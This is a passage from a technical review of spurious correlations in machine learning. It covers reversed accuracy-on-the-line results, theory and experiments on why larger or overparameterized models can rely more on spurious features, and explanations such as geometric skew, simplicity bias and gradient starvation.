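The first term is the correlation, across models, between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the selected new examples. The second term keeps the selection near the intended size.

Their strongest case is the task of detecting whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormal finding. The 1,800 models were trained on four public collections and tested on a fifth. Across all 71,433 test images, the correlation between accuracy on the familiar data and accuracy on the new data was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000, more than three quarters of the test images, the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on the familiar data tended to do worse on these images. Results on the other benchmarks varied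 widely. The table gives the largest subset of each benchmark for which the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

| Benchmark | New test examples | Largest subset with reversed relation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumor images, first new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Tumor images, second new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
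| Objects, new photo collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Wildlife cameras (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects, new artistic style (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

A search for reversed relations can be expected to find some, and the 6% for PACS is not very impressive. As a precaution, Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlations on models that were not used in the search. Random subsets kept the positive relation. The images that most models got wrong gave a correlation near zero, so the search had not simply collected difficult images. The effect weakened but remained when the search and the test used models from different network families.

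It is less clear that spurious features are the cause. On the wildlife benchmark, the selected images tended to show animals partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the rejected ones showed animals centered in the frame in daylight. On the X-rays, the subset differed from the full set in the patients' sex and race, the presence of medical devices, and the frequency of certain conditions of the membrane around the lungs. These differences are clues, but they don't identify a feature the models used. Automatic descriptions of the subsets in the photograph benchmarks gave inconsistent results.

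Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the relation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) added such labels for two image tasks, one of them using the satellite images. When models fitted the wrong labels, higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on new data. On the satellite images, the positive relation returned when training stopped before the models had fitted the errors. Salaudeen and colleagues' check with the most difficult test images addresses errors in the test labels, but not this effect of errors in the training labels.

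The loss of accuracy is also easy to overstate. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. The correlation of −0.60 describes a tendency in how the models rank, not how many points of accuracy the higher-ranked ones lose. Salaudeen and colleagues word their general claim differently in two versions of the abstract. In one, accuracy on the line "is often" an artifact of aggregation, while in the conference version it "can be" one. Because the benchmarks differ so much, the data fit the more cautious "can be" better.

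They also mention a possible reply, that a correlation which holds in aggregate isn't spurious. Under the definition used here, that depends on the settings of interest. The reply is reasonable for a company that cares only about the total number of correct answers on a stable mix of images. But a hospital also has to treat the patients in the subset, so for its purposes a cue that fails on them is spurious even if it raises average accuracy.

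## Why can a larger model rely more on a spurious feature?

In the 2019 experiments, group DRO worked best when a strong penalty or early stopping kept the network from fitting every training example. A larger network fits its training examples more easily, so extra size might do the same harm as a weak penalty. Sagawa and colleagues tested this in their 2020 paper by training models of many sizes on CelebA and Waterbirds.

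They trained with reweighting instead of group DRO. If $\hat{p}_g$ is the share of the training examples that belong to group $g$, the objective is

$$\min_{w}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\hat{p}_{g_i}}\, \ell(w; (x_i, y_i)),$$

so every group contributes the same total weight, however small it is. On Waterbirds, one image of a waterbird on land then counts about 60 times as much as one of a landbird on land.

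For CelebA, they trained a small image network, ResNet10, and varied its width from 1 to 96. The width sets how many features each layer computes. For Waterbirds, they passed each image through a fixed, pretrained network, multiplied the resulting vector by a random matrix, and set the negative entries to zero. This gave up to 10,000 "random features", and they trained only a logistic regression on top of them.

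| Model, with reweighting | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, large widths | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, all sizes that fit the training data | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as model size increased on both datasets, so anyone who chose a model by its average error would have picked a large one. But the large models did worst on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, even though they classified every training example from those groups correctly.

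A large model has enough capacity to avoid relying more on the spurious feature. It could in principle learn the same patterns as the small model and use its spare parameters to memorize the examples that the small model gets wrong. But training leads it to a different solution, and the rest of the 2020 paper is an attempt to explain why.

In the experiments in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, greater size increased reliance on the spurious feature mainly by cancelling the benefit of reweighting, so the title is broader than the result. With plain ERM, size made little difference to worst-group error, which was above 50% on CelebA at every width and about 44% on Waterbirds, even in models too small to fit the training data. Large reweighted models therefore had roughly the same worst-group error as ERM models of any size.

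### Two conditions for the harm

Real photographs differ in many ways at once, so Sagawa and colleagues also built an artificial dataset. Each of its 3,000 points has a label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$, both of which are either 1 or −1. In 90% of the points, called the majority, $a$ equals $y$. The input consists of 100 core features, each equal to $y$ plus random noise with variance 100, and 100 spurious features, each equal to $a$ plus random noise with variance 1.

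Any single core feature is almost useless, but averaging 100 of them reduces the noise variance to 1. A classifier that takes the sign of this average is right about 84% of the time in every group. The average of the spurious features has a noise variance of only 0.01, so it predicts $a$ almost perfectly. A classifier that uses this average instead is right 90% of the time overall but almost never in the minority groups.

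The team trained reweighted logistic regressions on random features of these inputs, as they had for Waterbirds. The lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit the training data. As the models grew very large, their worst-group error leveled off at around 55%. These models had high error on new minority points and very low error on new majority points. The groups differ only in how $y$ and $a$ combine, so the large models must have been using the spurious features.

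As a control, the team replaced the spurious features with noise centered on zero, which carries no information about $a$. The harm disappeared, and a large model had the lowest worst-group error. If the harm had come from a general tendency of large models to overfit, it should have persisted.

They then varied two properties of the data. One was the majority share $p_{\text{maj}}$. At 50%, where $a$ says nothing about $y$, large models had lower worst-group error than all the small ones, and as the share rose, size became more harmful. The other was the ratio

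$$r_{\text{s:c}} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{core}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2},$$

which measures how informative the spurious features are relative to the core features and equals 100 in the basic simulation. The team changed it through the spurious noise alone, so a classifier that used only the core features would have done equally well throughout. Small models beat large ones only when the ratio was at least 1. Size hurt the worst group only when both the majority share and the ratio were high enough, and it helped average error in every case.

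Plain ERM again did badly at every size, with a worst-group error above 48%, but a model can do this badly without memorizing. With a 90% majority, the rule with the lowest average error uses both kinds of feature. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, gives this rule an error of about 7% on average and 54% in the minority groups. The best rule for the reweighted objective ignores the spurious features and has an error of 16% in every group. The large reweighted models were far from this rule.

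### Why fitting everything favors the spurious feature

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that, among the solutions that fit the training data perfectly, training tends to find one that memorizes few examples. A model that uses the spurious feature has to memorize the minority examples. According to the team's conference slides, a model that relies on a noisy core feature instead has to memorize the outliers in every group, and these outnumber the minority examples if the majority is large.

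To prove a version of this, they needed a setting in which memorization has an exact meaning. They used a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and $N$ additional features that contain only noise:

$$x_{\text{core}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_{\text{core}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(a, \sigma_{\text{spu}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{noise}} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \tfrac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{N} I_N\right).$$

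Each training example has its own noise vector, with a squared length of about $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$. When $N$ is large, the noise vectors of any two examples are almost orthogonal, meaning that their dot product is close to zero. Adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the model's weights therefore changes the output on that example and hardly affects any other, in training or at test. The noise part of the weights has the form

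$$w_{\text{noise}} = \sum_{i} \alpha^{(i)} x_{\text{noise}}^{(i)},$$

and the model memorizes example $i$ if the coefficient $\alpha^{(i)}$ is larger in size than a fixed threshold.

With enough noise features, logistic regression can fit every example, and its loss then has no minimum, because scaling up all the weights always lowers it further. What matters is the direction in which the weights grow. The team defined it by adding an $\ell_2$ penalty and letting the penalty shrink to zero. Earlier work had shown that this limit has the same direction as the solution of

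$$\min_{w}\; \lVert w \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y^{(i)}\big(w \cdot x^{(i)}\big) \geq 1 \;\text{ for every } i,$$

and that gradient descent without any penalty converges to this direction too. The product $y^{(i)}(w \cdot x^{(i)})$ is the margin of example $i$, which is positive when the model classifies it correctly. So training picks the minimum-norm solution, the smallest set of weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

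Memorizing an example adds about $(\alpha^{(i)})^2 \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ to the squared norm. These costs simply add up, since the noise vectors are almost orthogonal, so a solution that memorizes many examples has a large norm. Two propositions compare the extreme cases. Proposition 1 says that, if the spurious feature has little noise, some solution that ignores the core feature has a squared norm of at most

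$$\gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\text{min}}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2},$$

where $n_{\text{min}}$ is the number of minority examples and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are constants. The spurious feature gives every majority example its margin, and only the minority needs memorizing. Proposition 2 says that every solution that ignores the spurious feature has a squared norm of at least

$$\frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2},$$

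where $n$ is the total number of examples. The core feature is so noisy that a fixed fraction of all examples falls short of the margin. When $n_{\text{min}}$ is a small enough part of $n$, the spurious solution has the smaller norm.

Theorem 1 extends the argument from these two extremes to all solutions. It assumes that the core noise variance is at least 1, the spurious noise is very small, and there are at least 100 minority examples. For a large enough $N$, the worst-group error is then at least 2/3 with high probability, which is worse than guessing. By comparison, a reweighted model with no noise features, trained on unlimited data with a core noise variance of 1 and no spurious noise, has a worst-group error below 1/4.

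The theorem also requires a majority share of at least $1 - 1/2001$, so at most one training example in 2,001 may belong to the minority. With 100 minority examples, the training set must contain at least 200,100 examples in total. Neither image dataset is nearly this imbalanced. In Waterbirds, about one training image in 20 is in a minority group.

The extreme ratio seems to come from the proof method. The proof constructs a solution that uses only the spurious feature, and its squared norm, about $1.7 + 6.8\, n_{\text{min}}/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$, is an upper limit on that of the minimum-norm solution. Each memorized majority example adds at least about $0.81/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$. The minimum-norm solution can therefore memorize at most about 8.4 majority examples for each minority example, ignoring some very small terms. With one minority example in 2,001, this is less than half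 a percent of the majority. A solution that memorizes so few has to rely heavily on the spurious feature, because relying on the core feature would leave far more examples short of the margin. The bounds are loose, and the simulation produced the harm with one minority example in ten. The theorem proves that the mechanism can occur, but it doesn't establish how much imbalance is required in a real dataset.

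### The cost of each solution in numbers

This idealized example illustrates the size of these quantities, using arithmetic that is not from the paper. Suppose there are 1,000 training points with exactly orthogonal noise vectors of length 1. The core noise variance is 1, and the spurious feature has no noise, so it equals $a$.

The first case is a model that uses only the spurious feature, with a weight of 1. Every majority point gets a margin of 1 and needs no memorization. Every minority point gets a margin of −1, so its noise vector has to contribute 2. This takes a coefficient of 2, which adds $2^2 = 4$ to the squared norm.

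A model that uses only the core feature, with weight $v$, gives each point a margin of $v(1+z)$, where $z$ is a standard normal random number. If the margin is below 1, the point's noise vector has to make up the shortfall, and the cost is the square of it. The average cost per point is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\; 1 - v(1+z)\big)^2\Big],$$

which is lowest, at about 0.46, when $v$ is about 0.68. Some two thirds of the points then need help from their noise vectors. Most of these are on the correct side already but too close to the boundary.

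With 50 minority points, the spurious solution costs about $4 \times 50 = 200$ and the core solution about $0.46 \times 1{,}000 = 460$. With 200 minority points, the costs are 800 and 460, and the core solution is cheaper. (The weight on the feature itself adds at most 1, which is negligible here. A better choice of the spurious weight would lower 200 to 190 and 800 to 640, without changing which solution is cheaper.)

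In this example, the true minimum-norm solution mixes both features. The next table gives approximate results for the best mixture, including its error on new minority points. The third row gives results for the first training set after subsampling, which discards majority points until the groups are equal in size.

| Majority points | Minority points | Cost, spurious only | Cost, core only | Cost, best mixture | Minority test error of mixture |
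|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 50 | 200 | 460 | 137 | 79% |
| 800 | 200 | 800 | 460 | 340 | 39% |
| 50 | 50 | 200 | 46 | 46 | 16% |

The model shifts gradually from the spurious feature to the core feature. As the minority grows from 50 to 200 points, the weight on the spurious feature falls from about 0.83 to 0.45, while the weight on the core feature rises from 0.46 to 0.63. At 200 minority points, the pure core solution has a smaller norm than the pure spurious one, but the model still uses both features and misclassifies 39% of new minority points, compared with 16% for a rule that uses only the core feature.

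### Why discarding data works and reweighting doesn't

Reweighting the examples leaves the limiting solution unchanged, because the minimum-norm problem requires a margin of at least 1 on every example, whether it counts once or 60 times in the loss. For an example with a large margin $m$, the logistic loss is about $e^{-m}$, so multiplying it by 60 has the same effect as reducing the margin by $\ln 60$, or about 4. This difference matters early in training, when margins are small, but becomes negligible as the model's weights grow and the margins increase without limit.

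Subsampling does change the solution, because it removes some of the points the model has to fit. In the example, it keeps all 50 minority points, so the total for the spurious solution stays at 200. The total for the core solution falls from 460 to 46, because that solution now has to fit only 100 points instead of 1,000.

Sagawa and colleagues found the same contrast in their experiments. On CelebA, subsampling leaves 5,548 of the 162,770 training images, or 3.4%. A large network trained on these had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted model, which was the smallest. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. With subsampling, larger models had lower average and worst-group error on CelebA, Waterbirds and the artificial data.

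Discarding images raised the average error. The largest ERM network, trained on all of CelebA, had an average error of 4.6%, less than half that of the subsampled network. Sagawa and colleagues describe a tension between using a large model and using all the data. Both lower the average error, but with their training methods only one of the two could be combined with a low worst-group error.

A strong $\ell_2$ penalty, which prevents a perfect fit, partly solves the problem. As with group DRO, it considerably lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted models. On CelebA and the artificial data, a small model still did best at the penalty the team used for this comparison. On Waterbirds, however, larger models seemed to do better, and with an even stronger penalty they seemed to do better on the artificial data as well. This fits the theory, in which a perfect fit causes the harm and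 extra parameters matter because they make such a fit possible.

### Related theory

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyze plain ERM with a squared loss. To measure reliance on the spurious feature, they replace the core part of an input with that of an unrelated example and compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label. For instance, they put a truck in front of the blue background from a photograph of a boat. If the output still tends toward "boat", the background can be the only cause.

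They first consider ordinary linear regression with more examples than input dimensions. Without a penalty, the expected covariance is zero, but an $\ell_2$ penalty makes the model rely on the spurious feature. They then prove that a random-features model with many more parameters than examples behaves like linear regression with a penalty of

$$\tilde{\lambda} = \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2}\left(\frac{\tilde{\mu}^2}{n} + \frac{\lambda}{p}\right).$$

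Here $\lambda$ is the penalty the user sets, $p$ the number of random features, $n$ the number of examples and $2d$ the input dimension. The constants $\mu_1$ and $\tilde{\mu}$ describe the linear and nonlinear parts of the activation function, which the model applies to each random feature.

The first term in the parentheses contains neither $\lambda$ nor $p$, so an effective penalty remains even when the explicit one is zero. This explains how a large model can rely on a spurious feature that an unpenalized linear regression would ignore. It also suggests that further growth should change little once a model is far larger than its training set, which is consistent with the plateau at 55% in the earlier simulation. The strength of the effect depends on the activation function. With 2,000 examples and 800 input dimensions, the common tanh activation gave an effective penalty of about 0.05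 and clear reliance on the spurious feature, while a nearly linear activation gave a penalty of about 0.005 and almost no reliance.

A penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature here, whereas a strong penalty reduced it in the 2020 experiments, because the objectives differ. A strong penalty helped the reweighted models by allowing the group weights to take effect, and plain ERM has no such weights. In the 2020 paper, strong penalties also failed to lower the worst-group error of ERM models, and sometimes raised it.

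Both of these theories concern the particular solution that training selects. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove a broader result about interpolation, which means fitting the training data perfectly. In a simple setting, no learning rule that fits every training example with a margin, however small, can satisfy certain invariance properties that researchers use to encourage fairness or robustness to distribution shifts. Choosing a different perfect fit would therefore not help in that setting. Wald and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds an invariant classifier there by not fitting every training example, and they checked their theory on simulated data and on Waterbirds.

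Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that their account assumes the spurious feature is less noisy than the core feature. Training might instead disfavor a core feature because it is complex, even if it is accurate.

### Does the harm appear in pretrained models?

The best-known counter-evidence comes from Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They trained BERT and three families of image networks at many widths and depths until the models fitted the training data almost perfectly. Some started from pretrained weights and others from random ones.

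Larger models did not have higher worst-group error in any of these series. Among the pretrained models, larger ones had lower worst-group error on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but size made no clear difference on two CelebA tasks. On Waterbirds, replacing an 18-layer pretrained network with a 152-layer one lowered worst-group error by about 18%. Size had a negligible effect among models trained from scratch. Pham and colleagues recommend larger pretrained models when group labels are unavailable.

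These results contradict the 2020 paper less than they seem to, because Pham and colleagues used plain ERM, and the 2020 paper also found no harm from size with ERM. When they repeated its Waterbirds setup with ERM, the worst-group error stayed near 50% beyond about 1,000 random features. Their new finding is that larger pretrained models do better, which the memorization theory doesn't predict.

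"Larger" also means different things in the two sets of experiments. In the 2020 Waterbirds experiment, every model started from the same fixed features of each image, and a larger model only had more random combinations of them. This lets it memorize more but adds no new information about the bird. A larger pretrained network may also represent the bird better, which makes the core feature less noisy and lowers $r_{\text{s:c}}$. In the theory, these two changes have opposite effects. This could explain why larger models did better on Waterbirds in the experiments by Pham and colleagues, although they did not measure how informative the features were.

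LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, showed that the effect of model size also depends on how the data are balanced. They fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, a set of online comments to be classified as toxic or not. They balanced the classes rather than the groups, which requires knowing only the labels and not the spurious attribute. One method discards examples from the larger class. The others sample the smaller class more often or give it more weight in the loss.

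When the classes were balanced with a suitable method, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy, with gains of up to 12 percentage points among models that fitted all their training data and up to 40 among models that did not. Without balancing, or with the wrong method, increasing model size either made no difference or lowered worst-group accuracy, most of all on CivilComments. When LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes and repeated Pham and colleagues' ResNet experiments, increasing model size helped much more on Waterbirds. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy at every model size but did not change the trend with size.

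Oversampling and extra weight failed on CelebA and CivilComments in the way the earlier theory suggests. Worst-group accuracy collapsed during training until it was no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the minority group within the smaller class, whose few examples the network trains on repeatedly. The weights may also have lost their effect, as in the minimum-norm argument, but the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

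Balancing the classes by discarding data worked well on CelebA, where the only small group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class and so loses no examples. It did harm on Waterbirds, where landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.31 to 1, because it discards more than two thirds of the landbirds, including most of the roughly 180 landbirds on water. Discarding only some of the larger class and then oversampling the smaller one gave the best results on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

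On Waterbirds and CelebA, worst-group accuracy kept rising as models grew well past the size at which they first fit all the training data, so a perfect fit doesn't always make extra size harmful. On CivilComments, it fell slightly past that size. LaBonte and colleagues say the reason for the difference is unclear, but that a favorable ratio $r_{\text{s:c}}$ on the two image datasets would explain it under the 2020 theory. The 2020 paper reweighted by group, but neither LaBonte and colleagues nor Pham and colleagues did, so their results don't show whether the 2020 paper's central finding would hold for whole pretrained networks trained with reweighting.

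*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models that match images with text, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. Without training on either task, the models classified hair color on CelebA and car type on UrbanCars, an artificial dataset in which the background and a second object are both spurious features. Across all the models, the rank correlation between size and worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on CelebA and 0.05 on UrbanCars.

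Larger models often also differ in their training data, so Sarridis and colleagues also made 26 comparisons in which only the size of the image network changed. The larger model was on average 2.63 points more accurate on ImageNet, but its worst-group accuracy was 0.56 points lower on CelebA and 4.22 points lower on UrbanCars. These averages are weak evidence that increasing size lowers worst-group accuracy. On CelebA the larger model did worse in 16 of the 26 comparisons, and 26 flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about a third of the time. On UrbanCars it did better in 12 and worse in 13, with large differences between models.

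The memorization theory doesn't apply directly to these models, since they never fit a training set for hair color or car type. But the matched comparisons weaken the case for choosing a larger model to protect the worst group. Pretraining dataset size correlated with worst-group accuracy at 0.57 on CelebA and 0.41 on UrbanCars, so the apparent benefit of larger models on CelebA may partly come from their pretraining data.

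## Why is a spurious feature learned when a reliable one is available?

The theory behind the 2020 experiments can't explain most failures on photographs, because it assumes that the core feature is noisy and that the spurious feature therefore adds information about the label. A bird's body determines whether it is a waterbird, so the background adds nothing for anyone who can see the body. ERM networks use the background even though a network that used the body alone could classify every training and test image correctly.

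Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, sharpened the puzzle with a dataset that has only four kinds of points. The core feature equals the label, 1 or −1. The spurious feature is also 1 or −1 and agrees with the label in most examples, like the ground under cows and camels. A linear classifier trained for long enough approaches the minimum-norm solution, which here has to satisfy

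$$w_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{spu}} \geq 1 \;\text{ (majority)}, \qquad w_{\text{core}} - w_{\text{spu}} \geq 1 \;\text{ (minority)}.$$

Adding the two conditions gives $w_{\text{core}} \geq 1$, so the smallest possible weights are 1 on the core feature and 0 on the spurious one. The classifier ignores the spurious feature, however strong the correlation. Real data or real training must therefore differ from this example, and researchers have offered four main explanations of how.

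### Geometric and statistical skew

Real cows, unlike the four points, vary in how easy they are to recognize. Nagarajan and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to growing numbers of handwritten digits and found that the weights needed for a margin of at least 1 on every image grew with the number of images. They suspect that larger samples contain more rare, difficult images, but they don't prove it. The majority is much larger than the minority, so fitting it through the core feature alone takes larger weights than fitting the minority does. Nagarajan and colleagues call this difference a geometric skew.

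Suppose that the hardest animals on their usual ground have a core feature of 0.2 times the label, while the few animals on unusual ground have a core feature equal to the label. (These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the paper.) A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 5 to give every example a margin of at least 1, so its squared norm is 25. With a weight of 5/3 on the core feature and 2/3 on the ground, the hardest majority examples get a margin of $0.2 \times 5/3 + 2/3 = 1$ and the minority examples get $5/3 - 2/3 = 1$. The squared norm is only about 3.2, so training favors this solution. It fits every training example, but it will mislabel a new cow on sand whose core feature is below 0.4.

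The general result compares two norms. Let $\lVert w_{\min} \rVert$ be the smallest norm with which the core features alone can fit the minority, and $\lVert w_{\text{all}} \rVert$ the smallest with which they can fit the whole training set. In its informal version, the theorem gives

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\lVert w_{\min} \rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{all}} \rVert}} \;\leq\; w_{\text{spu}} \;\leq\; \frac{\lVert w_{\text{all}} \rVert}{\lVert w_{\min} \rVert} - 1.$$

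If the minority is as hard to fit as the whole set, the upper bound is zero and the classifier ignores the spurious feature. The lower bound guarantees some reliance on that feature only if fitting the minority takes less than a quarter of the norm required to fit the whole set. Between these cases, the theorem allows a wide range of reliance.

The team then tested an image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They drew colored lines through each image, using ten color combinations, one per class. In training, half of the images had their own class's combination, and the rest had one of the other nine at random. Nagarajan and colleagues report an accuracy of 84.6% on images with this mix and 72.5% on a shifted test set. They attribute the drop to geometric skew, on the indirect evidence that fitting more CIFAR-10 images moved the network's weights further from their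 starting values. The distance grew when the learning rate, the size of each training step, was constant, but it leveled off when the learning rate decreased during training.

**Slow correction.** Even without a geometric skew, gradient descent can take an extremely long time to reach the minimum-norm solution. At the start of training on the four-point dataset, every example has the same influence. If the spurious feature agrees with the label in a share $p$ of the examples, the first step raises the core weight in proportion to 1 and the spurious weight in proportion to $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. At $p = 0.95$, the spurious weight grows 90% as fast as the core weight. Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance a statistical skew. For the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin, they derive the weights after training time $t$ exactly:

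$$w_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{spu}} = \ln(1 + 2pt), \qquad w_{\text{core}} - w_{\text{spu}} = \ln\big(1 + 2(1-p)t\big).$$

With $p = 0.95$, these formulas give the following values.

| Training time $t$ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious weight relative to core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.8 | 1.43 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 8.4 | 1.47 | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.0 | 1.47 | 11% |

The spurious weight never shrinks. The core weight outgrows it, but only logarithmically, because the gradients shrink as the loss falls. This classifier labels all four kinds of points correctly at every stage, so the spurious weight causes errors only if the spurious feature becomes stronger or the core feature weaker than in training. At $t = 10{,}000$, for example, the spurious feature would have to become almost six times as strong to cause an error.

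Statistical and geometric skew usually occur together, so Nagarajan and colleagues built data with only statistical skew. They made ten copies of each of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, one with every combination of lines, so that the lines carried no information about the class. They then duplicated the copies with matching lines until these outnumbered the others by ten to one. Duplicates do not change the geometry, because a classifier that fits an image also fits its duplicates. The network trained on these 455,000 images relied more on the lines than a network trained on the 50,000 balanced ones. Even the balanced network was not fully robust to changes in the lines, so Nagarajan and colleagues suspected further causes specific to neural networks.

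Duplicating an example is equivalent to increasing its weight in the loss. Reweighting does not change what a linear model converges to, but this experiment shows that it can have a large effect before convergence.

### Simplicity bias

A second explanation is that networks prefer whichever feature allows the simplest rule. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. The boundary needs one piece if all positive examples lie on one side of zero and all negative ones on the other, and six if the two classes alternate in seven bands along a line.

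In the experiment closest to this question, the simple feature gave the right label only 95% of the time, while each of the banded features determined it completely. Small networks trained on all the features reached 94.0% to 94.9% accuracy on new data. Shuffling the simple feature among the test examples, which removed its information about the label, reduced accuracy to 50%. The networks had not used the perfect features, although networks of the same sizes reached 100% accuracy when the simple feature was absent from the training data. The networks trained on all the features had training accuracy above 98%, so they had fitted most of the exceptions to the simple feature in a way that didn't generalize to new examples.

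Larger networks behaved similarly on images that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. One class showed a 0 above a car, and the other a 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit alone, and randomly swapping the photographs hardly changed their outputs. A network trained only on the photographs reached 95.4% accuracy.

Shah and colleagues also prove this for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear feature and one three-band feature. The trained network puts nearly all of its useful weight on the linear feature, even if the two classes are much closer together along that feature than along the banded one.

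It is well established that models trained on such artificial data can ignore a feature entirely. The idea that spurious features in natural data tend to be the simple ones is a hypothesis, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier work used partly artificial datasets because it lacked a general definition of a feature, and they define one for networks with one hidden layer. Simplicity bias can also do harm when there is no obvious spurious feature. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), a model may do worse on one of two equally large groups simply because that group's examples are more complex for the model.

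### Gradient starvation

Simplicity may explain which feature a network learns first, but not why it fails to learn the other one later. Gradient starvation is a proposed explanation. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) developed the idea into a theory for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

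With two classes, the cross-entropy loss of an example with margin $m$ is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, and the example's influence on the next training step is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}.$$

At the start of training, a photograph of a cow on grass has a margin of about 0 and an influence of 0.5. Once the grass alone gives it a margin of 5, its influence is about 0.007, about 75 times smaller. The photograph then contributes almost nothing to learning the shape of cows, even though it shows that shape clearly. Photographs of cows on sand still have a large influence, but there are few of them.

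The effect can be seen with points in a plane, arranged in two interlocking crescents. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the crescents were moved slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate and its boundary passed very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout and a different optimizer didn't restore the curved boundary.

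In the theory, $s_1$ is the strength of one feature and $z_2^*$ the trained network's response to another, weaker one. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{\mathrm{d} z_2^*}{\mathrm{d} (s_1^2)} < 0,$$

so making the strong feature stronger reduces the final response to the weak one. The proof treats the network as linear in its parameters and considers only two features with a slight coupling between them.

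One remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the network's outputs, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \hat{y}_i^2$. A very large margin then incurs a large penalty, so each example keeps some influence on training. On CelebA, a variant of this penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. The variant has four constants to tune, but training itself doesn't use the spurious attribute.

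The team's other well-known result, on colored digits, is less relevant to the puzzle because color is the better predictor in the training data. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a digit's shape predicts the label at most 75% of the time, while its color does so 80% or 90% of the time. With settings tuned on the test environment, the penalty raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4% on test data where the relation between color and label was reversed. The penalty made the network learn shape in addition to color. When the team erased the digits and left only the reversed colors, the networks with and without the penalty both scored 9.4%, so both had learned color.

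### The pull of cross-entropy toward large margins

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), Puli, Zhang and colleagues attribute the learning of spurious features over reliable ones to the kind of solution that cross-entropy favors. For a linear model, this is the minimum-norm solution, which may give some examples far larger margins than others.

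In one synthetic task, the core feature predicts the label perfectly and is just as simple as the spurious one. The core feature is 1 or −1, according to the label. The spurious feature is 10 or −10, and its sign matches the label in 90% of the training examples. Another 298 features contain only noise. For the examples where the spurious feature matches the label, a weight of 0.1 on it gives the same margin as a weight of 1 on the core feature, so achieving that margin with the spurious feature requires a much smaller weight norm.

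A linear model with 300 parameters fitted all 1,000 of its training examples, with a final loss of about $10^{-9}$. Even after 50,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy was below 40% on test data in which the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Accuracy was about 90% on new majority examples, where the spurious feature agrees with the label, and 30% on new minority examples, where it doesn't. The model had used the spurious feature to fit the majority and the noise features to fit the minority. It had fewer parameters than training examples, so overparameterization isn't necessary for this failure.

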